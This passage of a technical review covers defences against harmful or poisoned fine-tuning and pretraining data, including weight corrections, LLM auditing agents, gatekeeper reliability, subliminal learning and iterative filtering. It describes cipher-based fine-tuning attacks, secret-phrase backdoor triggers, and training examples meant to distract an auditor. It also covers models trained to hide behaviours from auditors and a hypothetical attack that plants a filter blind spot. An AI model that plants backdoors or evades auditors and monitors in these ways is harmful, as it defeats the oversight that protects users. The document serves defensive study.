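| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-It | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2% | 54.4% | 28.9% | 54.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8% | 56.8% | 29.9% | 54.8% |
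| Antidote | 37.3% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 52.2% |
| Panacea | 35.7% | 15.6% | 19.8% | 54.5% |

Safe LoRA did almost nothing here, although it worked well for Hsu and colleagues and fairly well in the AsFT experiments. Each group ran the competing methods with its own data and settings, and each found its own method best. A provider should therefore test a correction on several kinds of harmful file, including one unlike the examples used for tuning. In a test of this kind, where the harmful training data and test requests came from different datasets than Panacea's own examples, Panacea cut the harmful rate from 74.6% to 11.7% with 5% harmful data, but only from 84.8% to 41.7% with 10%.

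### An auditor that compares the models

A fixed set of harmful questions is the simplest release test, but Qi and colleagues' magic words got past one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to investigate instead. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, has access to the customer's dataset and to both the original and fine-tuned models. It can read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, send the same prompt to both models, run HEx-PHI and write code. It can also rewrite the HEx-PHI requests to match a pattern it has found in the data.

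The auditor can use the dataset to decide what to try and the original model to check whether fine-tuning caused the result. In one attack, the customer's data taught the model to communicate in a cipher. The auditor read three examples, worked out the cipher and sent both models an encoded harmful request. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. A moderation tool that checked only the training data would have found harmless text and gibberish.

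At the end of each audit, the auditor gives a risk score from 0 to 10 with its evidence, and the provider blocks the model if the score reaches a threshold. Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times. The attacks included ciphers, a backdoor, insecure code, subliminal learning and a file with only 1% harmful data. The table shows the share of audits that caught an attack at different false positive rates.

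| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus rewritten HEx-PHI requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The rewritten requests made the largest difference, because many of these models misbehave only when a prompt has the right form. Summaries helped the auditor find the 1% of the data that was harmful, which it could easily miss if it read only a few examples. The auditor caught every attack at least some of the time, but it caught subliminal learning least often.

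The best detection rate, 56.2% at 1% false positives, is less precise than it looks. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so the 1% is a single false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm would have reduced detection to 6.2%.

Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, a large service would get many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 56 of them along with 99 honest ones. A provider could examine high-scoring jobs more closely. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using only the training data and both models, then had a further auditor review the results. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single audit with that access cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job, so ten would still be affordable.

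Some of the false alarms were partly right. A model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. The auditor can't easily distinguish a customer who caused such damage by accident from one who intended it. If the auditor tries hard enough, it can also jailbreak a harmless model and wrongly attribute the result to the fine-tuning. The decision to release a model should depend less on the customer's intention than on how much worse the model behaves than the original under the same attack.

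An attacker could also write training examples that tell the auditor to ignore its findings. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their auditor this way, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Audits that don't depend on finding the right prompt

Several papers from 2026 look for traces of training in the model itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. It tested the adapter on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher, although the adapter had not been trained on ciphers. Each run summarised the model's answers as five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and at least one was right in 57.8% of runs. That figure isn't comparable with the auditor's 56.2%, because a provider can't block a model over one correct guess among five without knowing how often harmless models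 produce similar guesses.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for poisoning that affects one type of request, such as writing Python code. It first narrows down which task the attacker may have chosen, then tests the model on that task. The researchers trained 72 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by changing all of its weights. The attack worked in 16 of them, and the method identified the right task in 15, with no false positives among 18 clean models. Rewording the prompts weakened the attack and made it harder to detect.

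Two other methods try to detect changes that a model's ordinary answers don't reveal. *CANARY* (2026), which used synthetic medical advice, reports detecting harmful examples when they make up a far smaller share of the fine-tuning data than a classifier of the model's answers would need. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests models with another, deliberately restricted round of fine-tuning, which distinguished those with a hidden behaviour from otherwise identical controls when two prompting attacks could not.

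All of these results come from models with behaviour that researchers planted, and the planting method affects how well auditors do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that were trained not to confess. Auditors did better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training against confessing also made the audits harder. A provider should therefore test its auditor on models trained the way its customers train theirs.

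### What providers say they check

Microsoft describes two checks for its Azure fine-tuning service. It first screens the training data, and the fine-tuning job fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity. The customer pays nothing in that case and gets a message naming the type of harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the service accepts files with as few as 10 examples, the number Qi and colleagues needed for their attack. An auditor could at least read all of a file that small. OpenAI may be winding down the service, since its *Model optimization* page says the company is moving its fine-tuning workflows into legacy documentation.

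A release test can also change without the customer's data changing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's check after training with the same dataset and settings that had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Providers that record the test's version and keep the failed answers can find out whether the model or the test caused the failure.

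### Rare inputs and late discovery

Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000. A test with 330 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including such a prompt, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. If only a secret phrase triggers the behaviour, random prompts will practically never contain it.

The training data is then the best guide. Egler and colleagues' auditor found the backdoor's trigger by reading the customer's file, then confirmed that adding it to a prompt switched off the model's refusals. Finding a trigger this way is much harder after pretraining, where it might appear in 250 documents out of hundreds of millions. A company that downloads a finished model without its data can't search the data at all and has to rely on audits of the model alone.

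Weight corrections can leave a trigger in place too. The main experiments on Safe LoRA, Antidote and Panacea measured answers to ordinary harmful requests, so they don't show whether the corrections remove a backdoor. A provider that corrects a model should then rerun the release test, using any triggers the auditor found the first time.

Finding a problem late costs more when the training run is more expensive. A rejected fine-tuning job wastes perhaps $120, and the auditor's explanation can help the provider remove the responsible examples before trying again. A pretraining run is far too expensive to repeat casually, so its developer has more reason to filter the data first and to audit checkpoints during training.

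## What the gatekeeper must be trusted for

A model can be reliable enough for one gate and too unreliable for another. For example, a rewriter, unlike a filter, can add harm that nobody planted. The table shows what a developer relies on at each gate and compares a single error with a systematic bias (the same mistake on every example of some kind).

| Gate | What has to be right | One error | Systematic bias |
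|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Everything it lets through | One harmful example trains the model, or one useful example is lost | A whole kind of harm gets in, or a whole subject disappears |
| Relabelling | Everything it writes | One bad response enters the data | The trainee imitates the bias throughout the data |
| Reweighting | The relative scores of examples or passages | One passage counts too much or too little | One kind of harm trains at nearly full strength |
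| Regularizer | The reference model's whole output distribution | A wrong probability on a rare prompt has little effect elsewhere | The penalty holds the trainee near the flaw |
| Gradient projection | The few examples behind the alignment gradient | The direction shifts slightly, or a lot if there are only ten examples | Harm that the examples don't cover meets no resistance |
| Gradient routing | Labels for at least some examples of each harm | The deletable weights probably absorb most of it | The kept weights learn any harm that the labels always miss |
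| Reward gating | Verdicts on whatever the trainee learns to write | One hack earns a reward | The trainee finds the gap and uses it repeatedly |
| Weight correction | The models or examples that define the correction | One bad example changes little | Every corrected model keeps the same flaw |
| Release test | What it fails to find | One unsafe model goes out | Every model with that flaw goes out |

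Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw that Cheruvu and colleagues tested as a gatekeeper, shows how far a systematic bias can spread. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. An early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter with that bias removes ordinary text about gay people. If the same classifier then grades the trained model, a model that avoids the subject gets a better score.

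### Five properties to check separately

The first property is intent, meaning that the gatekeeper should be neither poisoned nor working against the developer. An ordinary accuracy test can't establish this. Suppose a filter judges 410 million documents correctly, except that it always passes the 250 containing a secret phrase. It misjudges fewer than one document in a million, but 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

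A gatekeeper must also be good at detecting the relevant harm. Jigsaw built Perspective to find rude comments that might drive people out of a discussion. When other researchers used it to find political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so harm after that point did not affect the score. A developer has to test the gatekeeper on the kind and length of text it will judge.

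The gatekeeper's errors should not follow patterns the trainee can exploit. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the trainee chooses what to write, as it did with Wong and colleagues' monitors. In supervised training, the trainee can't choose its examples, but an attacker who can test text on the gatekeeper can exploit the same patterns.

The gatekeeper should also stay the same while the trainee changes. A separate frozen model avoids the drift that weakened Wong and colleagues' probes, but only if the developer controls that model. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A developer who kept the same threshold would unknowingly have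 been using a much weaker filter.

Finally, a gatekeeper whose output the trainee imitates should be free of traits the trainee might pick up. That clearly applies to a model that rewrites responses, but it can also apply to a reference model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which small student models continued ordinary web text while a teacher with a favourite animal supplied probabilities for each next token. The students acquired the teacher's preference even though the researchers had screened out text that mentioned the animal. The training loss was a KL divergence between student and teacher, much like a regularizer's penalty. The usual reference model is a frozen copy of the trainee, which has no new traits to add, but a developer who substitutes another model could introduce some.

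Measuring a trait in the gatekeeper doesn't show how much of it the trainee would acquire. Tang and colleagues gave their teacher models a preference by training them on documents that stated it. When they moved the statement from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but the student picked up much less of the bias.

### Choosing between a weak and a strong model

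A small classifier is easier to trust in some respects. The developer can train it from scratch on known data, keep a copy and run it on large test sets with little compute, and it is very unlikely to be able to plan sabotage. But it can still be poisoned, since the smallest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments also learned the backdoor.

A strong model can recognize harm that a small one would miss. Egler and colleagues' auditor worked out a cipher from three training examples, which a toxicity classifier would be unlikely to do. But a strong model's mistakes may resemble the trainee's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was higher for models from the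 same company, and higher still for accurate models, even from different companies.

A gatekeeper can favour answers from models that make mistakes similar to its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The tests used factual and technical questions, so the size of the effect on safety judgements is uncertain.

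The gate's position should therefore influence which model the developer chooses as gatekeeper. A strong model that the developer only partly trusts is safer as a filter than as a rewriter, because a filter can only pass harm that is already in the data. Such a model can also work as an auditor if it has to support each accusation with evidence that a person or a weaker model can check by repeating the test, such as a prompt and the harmful answer. This protects against false accusations, but it doesn't reveal what a dishonest auditor left out.

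### Gatekeepers related to the trainee

Many gates use a model related to the trainee, often an earlier version of it. This preserves the trainee's style and abilities, but the two models may share a backdoor from pretraining. A frozen copy with the backdoor creates no training pressure to remove it from the trainee.

Shared ancestry also makes it easier for traits to pass between models. Cloud and colleagues had found this transfer only between models with the same base, but Tang and colleagues also found weaker effects between unrelated models. In their main comparison, teachers with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists. They then counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The table shows how common these students were across a wide range of training settings, and how far their probability of naming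 the animal typically exceeded the controls'.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

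Choosing an unrelated gatekeeper should greatly reduce the risk but won't eliminate it. In one run with different starting weights and data order, the rise was still 61.1 points. The effect also appeared when Tang and colleagues trained all of a student's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation, which suggests subliminal learning isn't only an artifact of that method. However, the models were small, and a preference for an animal is much simpler than a disposition to deceive.

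Models from different companies may still share ancestry. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A developer can run this comparison on a candidate gatekeeper and the trainee before relying on their independence.

### When the trusted data is contaminated

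Many gates rely on a small set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. This leads to a regress, because whatever justifies trusting those examples must itself be justified. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed why this matters by adding a few bad images to the trusted sets of five defences for image classifiers.

| Defence and measure | Clean trusted set | Bad images added | Result |
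|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: backdoor success after removal | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: backdoor success after removal | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image made the first detector worse than guessing. MW-Net, which learns example weights from trusted data much as Ren and colleagues' method does, was far more robust. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it kept more than half of its improvement over the 70.0% accuracy of undefended training. But those errors were random, and an attacker would choose them more carefully.

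Gates for language models may behave differently. SafeGrad's standard version uses trusted examples mainly to compare the trainee's probabilities with the original model's, which serve as the targets. A harmful answer among the examples should therefore do less damage than in the version that trains directly on the trusted answers.

#### What human readers catch

Zeng and colleagues also asked 48 professional data labellers to find poisoned images. Each labeller checked 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The labellers missed 8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the labels, 11% when it had changed both labels and images, and over 86% when it had changed only the images. The last figure is close to what guessing would give. They also flagged 9% of the clean images.

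Missed poisoned images matter much more here than false alarms, since a trusted set can be small and the developer can discard anything doubtful. If a labeller passes 818 of 900 clean images and 11 of 100 poisoned ones, 1.3% of the resulting set is poisoned, which is more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. For attacks that change only the images, about 9.5% of the set would still be poisoned, barely less than the 10% before the check. Clarke and colleagues' number lists are a similar case in text.

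### Growing a trusted core

META-SIFT tries to find clean data automatically by splitting a dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It assumes that poisoned data follows different patterns from clean data. It selected only clean images in the original paper's tests, but *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that it often selected poisoned ones when a developer trained only the last layers of a downloaded model.

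Zhang and colleagues address that situation with Trusted Core Bootstrapping, which starts without any trusted data or model. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the data and select 1% of each class as seeds. A seed has to belong to the largest cluster of its class at several layers of the model, and keep the same neighbours from one layer to the next.
2. Train the classifier on deliberately wrong labels for the seeds, along with the remaining data. This damages its performance on clean images more than on poisoned ones, so the images with the highest loss are probably clean. Add them to the seeds until the set contains a fifth of the data.
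3. Use this set to find the parts of the downloaded model that help with the real task, and reset the rest.
4. Train on the trusted set and keep adding the remaining images that look safest, stopping at 90% of the data.

The seeds were completely clean in 212 of 225 tests. After the whole procedure, backdoors worked less than 10% of the time, whether the attacker had poisoned the model, the data, or both with the same trigger.

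Developers need to choose carefully when to stop admitting data. In one test, stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 5.9% of the time. Stopping at 95% let in 88 poisoned images, and the backdoor worked 79.4% of the time. Stopping at 80% kept out all the poison but reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 80.6%. A developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't know these numbers and would have to choose a cautious limit.

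The method ends the regress by assuming that most examples in each class are clean and that clean examples look typical. Nobody checks the seeds. An attacker who knew the selection rules could make poisoned images look typical too. With the largest changes that Zhang and colleagues tested, 38 poisoned images got into the seeds and the backdoor worked 92.5% of the time. They have not tried the method on language, where open-ended responses don't fall into classes with an obvious majority.

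### Letting each model filter data for the next

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes improving the gatekeeper and the data together. A developer trains a model on a corpus, has it remove documents that violate a written set of principles, trains a new model on what remains, and repeats. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to help filter the data for Llama 3, but Young knows of no study of repeating this process deliberately and presents no experiments.

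The paper proves that the process must stop. Each round can only remove documents, so the corpus eventually reaches a point where the model trained on it approves of everything left. But the proof holds however bad the filter is. If the first model approved of every document, the process would stop at once with every harmful document still in the corpus.

A second result is that if every round removes a share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. This requires each round to catch documents that earlier rounds missed. An unchanged model would give those documents the same scores again and remove nothing. A newly trained model may judge some of them differently, but it shares its predecessor's principles and most of its training data, so it will probably miss many of the same documents.

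Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful documents, 100 of which are of a kind that none of the models recognizes, and each round removes 80% of the others that remain. The first round removes 72% of the total. A developer who expected that rate to continue would greatly underestimate how many harmful documents remain after later rounds.

| Round | Harmful documents expected at a constant 72% | Harmful documents actually left | Share of these in the blind spot |
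|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 | 36% |
| 2 | 78 | 136 | 74% |
| 3 | 22 | 107 | 93% |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | Over 99% |

By the fifth round, the filter removes almost nothing, which is also what would happen if the filtering had succeeded. So the process can converge on a shared blind spot, and the developer can't detect this by asking the final model about its own data. Young acknowledges a related risk, that filtering could leave behind documents that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

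An attacker might even create the blind spot. The first model trains on the unfiltered corpus, so planted documents could teach it to approve any text containing a secret phrase. If the planted documents contain that phrase, they would pass the filter and teach the next model to do the same. This attack is hypothetical, but using an independent gatekeeper for the first round would be a sensible precaution.

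#### Whether a cleaner model filters better

Evidence on toxicity counts against Young's suggestion that a model trained on clean text would notice harmful text because it looks unusual. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from pretraining made a model worse at identifying toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added 4chan text to the pretraining data. The resulting models were at first more toxic than models trained without it, but became less toxic than those models once researchers steered them away from toxicity. Treating unusual text as suspect could also reinforce mistakes. If an early round of filtering removed most text about gay people, later models might find the rest unusual and remove that too.

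The bias would not necessarily grow as each model imitates the last. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. Traits usually stayed level or faded when each round started with a fresh model. They could grow when preference training continued from the previous model, but not when it restarted from the original. Young's process also trains a fresh model each time, which is reassuring, but it never restores the text it removes.

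Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, tested repeated filtering on 11.5 million image-caption pairs. In each round, their model selected the 30% or 40% of pairs that seemed to match best and gave them twice the weight of the others. The resulting models did better than models that weighted all pairs equally in training. The method keeps every pair in the training data and selects from all of them again in the next round, to avoid "converging to a biased set of easy samples".

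That works for mismatched captions but not for poisoned data. If the model selects 30% of the data, a rejected example still appears 77% as often as before, so 250 planted documents would count as about 192. A developer filtering for safety could instead train only on approved documents but have each new model score the whole original corpus again, so that useful text rejected earlier could return. The process would no longer be certain to stop, so the developer would have to set the number of rounds in advance.

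### What records and spot checks add

Young argues that people can audit a filtered corpus more easily than a model's weights because they can read a sample of the documents. Sampling works for common problems. If reviewers read 3,000 random documents and recognize no harm in any of them, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the corpus contains harm they would recognize. But in a corpus of 410 million documents, 0.1% is 410,000 documents. Reviewers would have to read about 4.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of 250 planted ones.

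Reviewers are more likely to find filtering mistakes among documents that score just below the threshold, or on which two unrelated gatekeepers disagree, than among random ones. They can also sample the removed documents to see which subjects the filter is deleting. Several people should read all of the trusted set, since it may contain only 100 examples and an error there can affect the whole training run.

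Provenance records capture some of what readers can't see in the data itself. For each example, the developer can store its source, its collection date, any model that wrote or changed it, the version of the gatekeeper that approved it, and the score the gatekeeper gave it. If a source or gatekeeper later turns out to be compromised, the developer can find the affected examples and retrain without them. The records must be hard to alter, or an attacker with inside access could add data with a false history.

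A record can't show that an example is harmless, since a reputable website may carry planted text. The record also loses much of its value if nobody can run the gatekeeper again. Jigsaw is closing its Perspective classifier at the end of 2026, and researchers won't be able to check old scores against it after that. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but a developer investigating a past decision on other text needs the gatekeeper's weights as well as its name.

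## Comparing costs, combining gates and checking that they work

A developer who has found several gates that could stop a threat still has to decide which are worth the resources they use. Suppose a fine-tuning service receives 10,000 examples of 400 tokens each. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them for one pass, and it has a 2-billion-parameter guard model.

This rough estimate assumes that a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and six to train on one. Ordinary training then takes 6 × 7 billion × 4 million = 1.68 × 10¹⁷ operations. For the guard to read every example once takes 2 × 2 billion × 4 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or about 10% as many.

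The table extends this estimate to the other gates, treating all 400 tokens as the response. It assumes that the guard flags 5% of the examples, that a 7-billion-parameter rewriter reads each original and writes a replacement of the same length, and that gradient projection uses equal amounts of trusted and customer data at each step.

| Gate | Trusted model's work per example | Extra compute | Good data or learning lost | Undoing a mistake |
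|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | One guard pass | 10% | Harmless examples that the guard flags | Restore the examples and retrain |
| Relabelling flagged examples | One guard pass, plus a rewrite if flagged | 13% | Details that the rewriter leaves out | Restore the originals and retrain |
| Regenerating every response | One reading and one rewrite | 67% | The same, across the whole file | Restore the originals and retrain |
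| Token weights in five-token chunks, with a KL penalty | 80 guard passes and one reference pass | 419% | Harmless passages with low scores | Change the scores and retrain |
| KL penalty alone | One reference pass | 33% | Tasks unlike anything the reference would write | Lower the penalty and retrain |
| Adding 5% trusted examples | None | 5% | Some coherence | Change the examples and retrain |
| Gradient projection | One reference pass per trusted example | 133% | Learning that conflicts with the trusted examples | Retrain |
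| Gradient routing | One guard pass | 10% | Useful learning that ends up in the deletable weights | Put the deleted weights back, if saved |
| Safe LoRA | None | Almost none | Learning in the layers it changes | Return to the saved update |
| Release test | None during training | Depends on the test | An honest customer's model, after a false alarm | Test again |

Most of the compute for chunk scoring goes into rereading the response, a total of 16,200 tokens per example. A guard that scores every token in one pass would cut the extra compute from 419% to 43%. Over three training passes, the guard's share falls to about 3% because the service can reuse its scores, but a KL penalty still adds 33% if the program recomputes the reference's probabilities on each pass.

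Counting operations can underestimate the resources a method uses. The table implies that gradient projection takes 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training, but Yi and colleagues measured almost four times as much GPU memory-time for SafeGrad.

In reinforcement learning, the monitor has to read every attempt. Wong and colleagues generated 256 attempts at each of 400 steps in their coding experiments, or 102,400 per run. By the same rule, generating and training on a token takes eight operations per trainee parameter, so a judge that uses four times as many parameters as the trainee would double the compute. A probe adds very little compute because it reads activations the trainee already produces. Mistakes are also harder to undo because later attempts depend on earlier updates, so the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the mistake.

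Defences also differ in what they require besides compute. *SLDR* (2026), which proposes a repair after training, notes that defences during fine-tuning usually require changes to the training pipeline and may also need safety data, a guard model or assumptions about the customer's data. According to *Antibody* (2026), hardening a model before fine-tuning only has to be done once, but the protection can't adapt to later data. Corrections after training give the provider more control over what it releases, because other defences may work only with certain training settings.

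### How much gets past two gates

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 examples are harmful, and a filter misses 10% of them, leaving 20. If a second gate independently misses 20%, 0.2 × 20 = 4 get past both. But if the second gate runs the same guard model with the same question on the same text, all 20 will get past it. The difference between 4 and 20 could decide whether an attack succeeds, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples. However, they didn't mix in any harmless data.

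A provider therefore needs to know how often the second gate misses examples that the first has missed. It can measure this by running both gates on known harmful examples, but it needs many of them, because the first gate would miss only about 20 in a test of 200. If the second gate missed 4 of those 20, its true miss rate on such examples could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

Adding another filter also removes more good data. If each filter wrongly flags 4% of harmless examples, the first drops 392 harmless examples and 180 harmful ones. An independent second filter drops another 376 harmless examples but only 16 more harmful ones. A gate that keeps the examples, such as a regularizer, is often a better addition.

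Buying a guard from another company may not make its errors independent. Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models that share a base architecture, apart from the overlap within one company. Goel and colleagues suggest that even an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of judge, and cascades of the two kinds brought only small gains.

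It is therefore safer to choose gates that also use different information.

| Pair | What differs | What the second gate can add |
|---|---|---|
| Two guards reading the same responses | The model | Probably little, if they share blind spots |
| A filter, then chunk weights from the same guard | The information | Protection from harm hidden by a reassuring ending |
| A guard filter, then projection onto a trait | Both | Ordinary-looking text that shifts the trainee's behaviour |
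| A guard filter and added trusted examples | The added examples need no verdict on the customer's data | Protection when harmless data erodes refusals |
| A guard filter, then an auditor that tests the finished model | Both | Bad behaviour that is not visible in the data |

O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining filter and Circuit Breaking complement each other in a similar way, since one acts on the data and the other on the model's activations. Together they handled dangerous text in prompts. They also resisted attacks on the model's activations better than filtering alone did, and performed comparably to it on other tests.

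### Gates that interfere with each other

Gradient routing needs the examples a filter would drop. If the filter runs first, the deletable weights have nothing to learn from, and the harmful examples it missed train the rest of the model as usual. A developer who wants routing should leave the filter out.

Penalties can cause the same problem in reinforcement learning. Once the trainee stops producing the hacks that the monitor detects, nothing is left to route. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. With a single monitor, the developer can penalize flagged attempts only when the kept adapter is working alone, as Ward and colleagues did in their toy environments.

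A regularizer can also make a release test less informative, as when Zhao and colleagues' penalty made backdoored models look safer in ordinary tests.

### Testing defences under the same conditions

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences and tests some of them with common models and evaluation methods. The tests use base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

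One experiment tested whether Antidote's pruning and Safe LoRA's projection could remove a planted backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a Shakespeare quotation. The table shows how often the models complied with 50 harmful requests containing the trigger, before and after each correction.

| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
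| Llama 3B, base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Safe LoRA helped more consistently but left most of the backdoor in place on the Llama models. Antidote helped only one model, and it made the 3-billion-parameter base model comply with 88% of harmful requests even without the trigger, up from 4%. Li and colleagues point out that pruning can't be reversed, so a provider should save the weights first. Neither correction reliably removed another backdoor planted in the layer that turns tokens into vectors, because neither edits that layer.

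The last row is weak evidence for Safe LoRA, because the backdoor hardly worked before the correction. In another experiment in the same paper, the same kind of attack on the same model worked 56% of the time. The difference could have come from retraining or from a change in the setup. Either way, a provider should check that an attack works before testing a defence against it.

The tests also show that a provider should vary the share of harmful data when checking a defense, because a defense can look nearly perfect after harmless fine-tuning and still fail when some of the data is harmful. SaLoRA keeps LoRA updates away from directions that matter for safety. After harmless fine-tuning, the Llama instruct model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model refused only 16% with SaLoRA and 4% without it.

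Lisa reduced harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% on that model, but the experiment can't show whether it preserves learning, because the model barely learned the task. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 53.0% with ordinary training and 55.4% with Lisa, and Li and colleagues conclude that Lisa did not reduce it. They also write that Lisa and Vaccine, a method that hardens the model beforehand, complement each other, but the experiment they cite did not test the two together.

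### An evaluation procedure

Kaczér and colleagues measured four outcomes that a provider can use to check any gate: harmful behaviour on general questions, behaviour on the narrow training task, learning of harmless tasks, and coherence. The harmless tasks should include one that differs from what the model already does, such as arithmetic with redefined operators. Coherence matters because a model that writes nonsense may appear safe.

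A provider should also look at sample answers to check that its measure of harm works. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) used a harm score that counted words such as "illegal" and "harm". A polite refusal could score 30 out of 100 for explaining that the request was illegal and harmful, while a dangerous answer that avoided the listed words scored 0. The score sometimes fell after a successful attack because the model had stopped refusing. The paper therefore relied mainly on a separate moderation model to judge the content.

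#### Runs to compare with

The provider should train one model without the gate and another with as many examples removed at random as the gate removes. In the example above, the filter drops 180 harmful and 392 harmless examples. Dropping 572 at random would remove only about 11 harmful ones. If the model trained after random removal is just as safe as the filtered one, the guard's selection of examples made no difference to safety.

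Similar controls exist for other gates. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor with 50% accuracy, which penalizes attempts without giving the trainee any useful information about hacking. For GRAFT, Ward and colleagues used a run without routing to separate the effect of routing from the effect of deleting an adapter. Where perfect labels exist, training with them also shows how much a better gatekeeper could help.

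These comparisons should cover several shares of harmful data (such as 0%, 1%, 5% and 25%) and the training settings that a customer can choose. For each attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result in which the model stayed useful. A provider that fixes the learning rate needs to search fewer settings.

#### How much results vary between runs

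Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine with Booster, which makes a model less sensitive to simulated harmful training. They then fine-tuned the hardened model on 500 harmful examples and tested it with ten harmful requests. It refused 20% of them, compared with 50% for a model hardened with Booster alone. It is unclear how much worse the combination is, because when they repeated the whole process with the same settings, the model refused 40%.

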